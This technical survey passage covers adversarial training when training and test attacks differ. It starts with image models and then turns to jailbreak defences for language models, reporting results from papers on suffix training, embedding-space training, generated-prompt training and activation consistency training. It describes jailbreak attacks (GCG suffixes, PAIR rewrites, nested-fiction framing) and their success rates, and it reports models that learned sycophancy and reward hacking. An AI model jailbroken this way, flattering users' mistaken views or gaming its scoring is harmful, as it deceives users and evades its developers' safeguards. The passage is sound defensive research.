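The rule gives roughly two thirds to three quarters of the highest union accuracy and avoids the steepest drop in clean accuracy. The peaks in source accuracy are flat, however. For the ResNet-18 with an ℓ2 source, λ = 0.25 and λ = 0.5 differ by only 0.03 points of source accuracy but by 2.8 points of union accuracy. When several values of λ are nearly tied on source accuracy, the largest is the best choice if its clean accuracy is acceptable. Source accuracy should also be measured with a longer attack than the one used in training, or the rule may favor overfitting of the kind seen with Recolor.

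The rule fails on ImageNette with an ℓ2 source, where source accuracy is highest without any penalty. A fixed limit on lost clean accuracy works better there. A limit of three percentage points would allow λ = 0.5, which raises union accuracy from 0.00% to 2.88%.

Substitute attacks give more direct information. A defender can tune λ on a few attacks left out of training, such as StAdv and a larger ℓp ball, and keep others, such as those in ImageNet-UA, for a final test. The substitutes need to be varied, because tuning on StAdv alone would favour a strong penalty that does little against the ℓ2 attack. For the wide ResNet, accuracy on StAdv rises steadily with λ, while accuracy on ℓ2 changes of size 1 stays between 20% and 22.3%.

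Given an estimate of the gain from such tests, the choice of λ depends on how often attacks occur. If every mistake is equally harmful, raising λ from 0 to 0.3 for the wide ResNet is worthwhile when at least 22% of inputs come from an attacker who can use any attack in the union. Raising it further to 0.7 is worthwhile only above 69%. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, these thresholds fall to about 3% and 18%.

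## Training and test attacks that differ in language models

Training and test attacks also differ for language models. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an altered prompt that makes the model answer one anyway. A defender can train on jailbreaks, but strong ones take a lot of work to produce because text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be moved a small step along a gradient as pixels can. Defenders therefore train on attacks that are easier to produce, such as a short added string or a small change to the numbers that represent the words. Users may later try longer strings, role-play or a simple rewording.

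### Short suffixes in training, long ones in use

A suffix attack searches automatically for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. Longer suffixes are stronger but take more computation to find. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked how long the training suffix must be to protect against a longer one.

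Their theory concerns a much simpler model, a single layer of linear self-attention. Its prompt contains $N$ solved examples $(x_i,y_i)$ of a regression problem and a query $x_q$. The answers follow $y=w\cdot x$, with a new $w$ for each prompt, so the model must infer $w$ from the examples (in-context learning). The attacker appends $M$ more examples and moves the input of each by up to ε, so $M$ corresponds to suffix length.

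Fu and colleagues couldn't solve the exact training problem, so they minimized an upper bound on its loss. If each input has $d$ independent coordinates with variance 1, the resulting model predicts

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{a(M_{\text{train}})}\cdot\frac1N\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q),\qquad a(M)=1+\frac{d+1}{N+M}+\frac{\varepsilon^2 d\,M^2}{(N+M)^2}.$$

Their Theorem 2 then bounds the model's expected error under an attack of length $M_{\text{test}}$:

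$$\text{error}\ \le\ 2d\Big(1+\frac{a(M_{\text{test}})}{a(M_{\text{train}})^2}\Big).$$

When the last term of $a(M)$ dominates and the suffix is short compared with the prompt, $a(M)$ grows like $M^2$. The fraction in the bound then scales as $M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$, so it stays the same if the test suffix becomes four times as long and the training suffix twice as long. Fu and colleagues conclude that training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length $M$.

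This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the bound never falls below $2d$. A model that ignores its prompt and always predicts zero has an error of only $d/2$ under any attack. The table gives a calculation that is not in the paper, for $d=20$, $N=100$, $\varepsilon^2=d$ (the scale that the paper assumes) and a test suffix of length 80:

| Training suffix length | Bound on error under attack | Error without an attack |
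|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,229 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 199 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 61 | 8.5 |
| 40 | 43 | 9.4 |
| Always predict zero | 10 (exact) | 10 |

Longer training suffixes lower the bound by shrinking the predictions towards zero, which makes the model nearly useless on clean prompts. The model then resembles the constant models that have zero variation in the image theory. The square-root rule describes how the bound scales, but the bound can't show that the trained model is better than one whose output doesn't depend on the prompt.

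Evidence from real models is more encouraging. Fu and colleagues adversarially trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They used GCG, a standard gradient-guided search, and tested with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers, by at least 30% at every test length. Training took about 12 to 14 hours with 20-token suffixes and 18 to 20 hours with 50-token suffixes.

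For all five models, the success rate of GCG had a correlation above 0.7 with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. This supports the general idea but does not test the square root precisely. Success rises with test length and falls with training length, so other ratios, such as $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$, would probably also correlate with the success rate.

The relationship was less reliable for attacks not used in training. For Llama-3-8B, the correlation was 0.26 under one unseen suffix attack and 0.0 under another. For the models without a significant correlation, training still kept the success rates of these two attacks at or below 50%. Two other suffix attacks almost always failed after training, so their success rates had little variation that length could explain.

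Longer training suffixes also gave little extra protection against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request. On Vicuna-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 84% to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, and to 55% after training with 50-token suffixes. The test set had only 100 requests, so part of the difference between 42% and 55% may be chance. Training with 20-token suffixes also reduced the success rate of a second attack without a suffix, which hides the request in nested fiction, from 76% to 0%. Suffix length therefore seems to matter mainly against attacks that use a suffix.

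### From embeddings to words

A language model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs these vectors instead of the tokens, so it can use PGD. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), CAT took 6 to 17 minutes per model, compared with 9 to 20 hours for the suffix training above, although the hardware may have differed.

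Here the source and target threat models do not contain each other. A perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no word, and an added suffix or a rewritten request is not a small movement of the original vectors. Fu and Wang wanted to explain why CAT nevertheless protects against attacks made of words. They used the same kind of linear model but added an embedding matrix $W$. In training, the attacker moves each embedded example by up to ε. In testing, the attacker moves the last $M$ original examples by up to ρ before the model embeds them. The bound on the error is

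$$\mathcal{O}\Big(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4+\varepsilon^4}\Big)+\mathcal{O}(1),$$

where $\sigma_i(W)$ are the singular values of $W$. For a fixed $W$, a larger training radius ε lowers the bound. However, $W$ is itself a result of training, and the theorem doesn't describe how its singular values change with ε. A larger ε also shrinks this model's predictions towards zero, so a lower bound again need not mean a more useful model.

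The bound is large when some singular values are very large or the smallest is very small. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on their spread,

$$\beta\sum_i\big(\sigma_i(W)-\bar\sigma(W)\big)^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is their mean. They call the method ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with six attacks, two of which are in the table. Each cell gives the results for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order. The win rate is the percentage of ordinary instructions on which a judge model prefers the answer to that of an older reference model, adjusted for length.

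| Model | Success of GCG | Success of PAIR | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
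| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

Training against attacks on embeddings clearly also protects against attacks made of words, including rewritten requests, but it lowers the win rate on every model. The benefit of ER-CAT's new penalty is much less clear. On Vicuna and Mistral, ER-CAT recovered some of the lost win rate but gave slightly weaker protection. On Llama-3.1, it lost another 16 points of win rate with little gain in robustness.

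Fu and Wang also lowered the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The lower weight could itself explain the better answers on Vicuna and Mistral. Varying β from 0.2 to 1.0 had little consistent effect, which they attribute to the optimizer. A run with weight 0.1 and no penalty would show whether the singular values matter.

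### Fluent prompts that training misses

The choice of training attack sometimes seems to make little difference. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects some of a model's attention heads and rescales them. It rejected 96.44% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests and 96.58% when trained on three families of attack, though a high average is possible even when one attack nearly always works.

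Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found such an attack for models trained on embeddings. They produced varied, fluent prompts with a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given answer. The table gives the success rates of four attacks on Llama-3-8B. "Any attack" is the counterpart of union accuracy, computed over five attacks. The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answers.

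| Training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT (token and embedding attacks) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Generated prompts with CAT (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

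CAT looks strong against the first three attacks but fails against the fourth. Hu and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The inner search may miss the worst change near a training prompt, and the training prompts may not cover the prompts that people write. CAT addresses only the first error. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), addresses both by applying CAT to the generated prompts.

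They support DAT with a bound. Let $\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}$ be the expected worst-case loss on real prompts and $\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}$ the same quantity on generated ones. If the absolute loss never exceeds $M$ and the two prompt distributions differ by at most η on average in total variation distance, then

$$|\mathcal{R}_{\text{pop}}-\mathcal{R}_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\eta.$$

This bound covers a change of prompts while the set of embedding perturbations stays the same, so it doesn't bound the threat-model gap. Nobody can measure η exactly, because the true distribution of prompts is unknown. The training loss is a difference of log-probabilities, which has no upper limit unless the training setup imposes one.

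DAT's large improvement is only partly evidence of transfer, because the generated prompts in the test come from the same method as those in DAT's training, although the requests differ. CAT's failure is better evidence about transfer, since it shows that a model can be robust to every small change in the embeddings and still be vulnerable to ordinary-looking text.

### Matching activations between plain and altered prompts

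Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced a penalty closer to variation regularization. Activation consistency training (ACT) compares a plain prompt with an altered version of it, for example a harmful request with and without a role-play around it. Its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{altered}})-h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{plain}})\big\|_2^2\Big],$$

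where $h_{\theta,t,l}$ is the model's internal activation at token $t$ and layer $l$. The weights θ change during training, while θ₀ are the original weights, so the plain prompt gives a fixed target. The average covers all layers but only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, the model's behaviour diverged.

An earlier test motivated the method. Copying the activations from a plain question into a run on a version of the question that suggested a wrong answer raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided that answer from 49% to 86%. Copying them at only one layer raised it to 65%.

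For jailbreaks, they trained on 830 to 1,330 pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one. They compared ACT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to respond to the altered request with its own response to the plain one. The table gives results for the original model, ACT and BCT, in that order. ClearHarm and WildguardTest are collections of harmful requests, and the last two columns show results on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

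| Model | ClearHarm, attack success | WildguardTest, attack success | XSTest, answered | WildJailbreak, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 13.5 / 3.5 | 44.4 / 24.6 / 17.4 | 74.4 / 75.6 / 72.1 | 93.3 / 95.2 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 56.3 / 11.0 | 55.5 / 38.7 / 18.4 | 93.0 / 94.2 / 93.0 | 97.1 / 100 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 52.2 / 2.9 | 47.2 / 24.0 / 8.4 | 89.5 / 81.4 / 77.9 | 98.1 / 95.2 / 73.1 |

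BCT prevents many more jailbreaks, while ACT usually does less harm to helpfulness. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, ACT also answered about eight percentage points fewer of the harmless XSTest requests, though the set has only 86 prompts and the difference may be due to chance. The tests used new harmful requests but combined them with both seen and unseen jailbreaks, so the results don't isolate transfer to unseen attacks.

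ACT did better against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Irpan and colleagues trained on several question sets and tested on MMLU, a separate collection of exam questions. With ACT, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer 80.1% of the time, up from 67.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 81.4% to 83.3%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoidance hardly changed (86.0% to 86.7%) and ordinary accuracy fell from 90.3% to 87.8%.

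During sycophancy training on Gemma 3 4B, BCT *increased* the distance between the activations that ACT trains the model to match, yet it protected the model about as well as ACT did. A model can therefore be robust without the small feature movement that variation regularization aims for. Small movement may not be sufficient here either, because even if the activations at the shared tokens match exactly, the model can still attend to the altered part of the prompt while it writes its answer.

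### How close these methods are to variation regularization

| Method | What the training compares | Search for a worst case | Supporting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation regularization, for images | Features of two perturbed versions of an input | Yes, for the largest distance | On the rise in loss, given target variation |
| Short-suffix training | No pair; it trains on the attacked prompt | Yes, for a harmful answer | On error by suffix length, for a linear model |
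| ER-CAT | No pair; it penalizes the spread of singular values | Yes, for a harmful answer | On error by embedding radius, for a linear model |
| DAT | No pair of prompt versions | Yes, around generated prompts | On a change of prompts, not of attack |
| ACT | Activations for a plain and an altered prompt | No | None |

ACT most resembles the penalty on sensitivity, since it measures each distance from the unaltered input. Because it does no search, it can miss large movements caused by alterations that are not in its training pairs. It also takes much less compute. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) applies the same kind of loss to models that reason before answering. The method stores the plain-prompt activations in advance, so each training step needs only one forward and one backward pass.

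Among methods that search for a perturbation, the closest to variation regularization is in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text. The method searches for a bounded change to the instruction embeddings and penalizes the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without that change, much as TRADES does for images. It is meant to make models less sensitive to prompt format, so it isn't evidence about jailbreaks.

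### Consistency that transfers badly

The strong BCT results don't carry over to every setting. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) also trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT and tested it on ClearHarm. Attack success was 49% before training and 51% after, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reported a fall from 76.4% to 11.0%. Gautam and colleagues updated only small added modules and used far fewer training prompts, 164 for this model, which may explain the difference. A variant that matches attention patterns lowered attack success on the same model to 24%, but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training.

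They also tested transfer between different problems on Gemma 3 27B. BCT on jailbreaks reduced a measure of sycophancy to 42% of its original value. But when they used BCT to stop the model from giving distressed answers after repeated rejection by a user, jailbreak success rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

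Consistency training can also preserve a fault the model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), the starting models had been deliberately made to misbehave. ACT lowered reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how work is scored) in all 20 runs, by 55.2 percentage points on average. But it raised sycophancy by 18.8 points on average and lowered it in only two of 20 runs. Africa and Mani explain that these models were often sycophantic even on plain prompts, so the training target contained the fault.

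Adversarial training with a variation penalty is partly protected against this because its classification loss uses correct labels. ACT has no such term and depends entirely on the model's behaviour on plain prompts. Irpan and colleagues avoided the problem in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model already refused.
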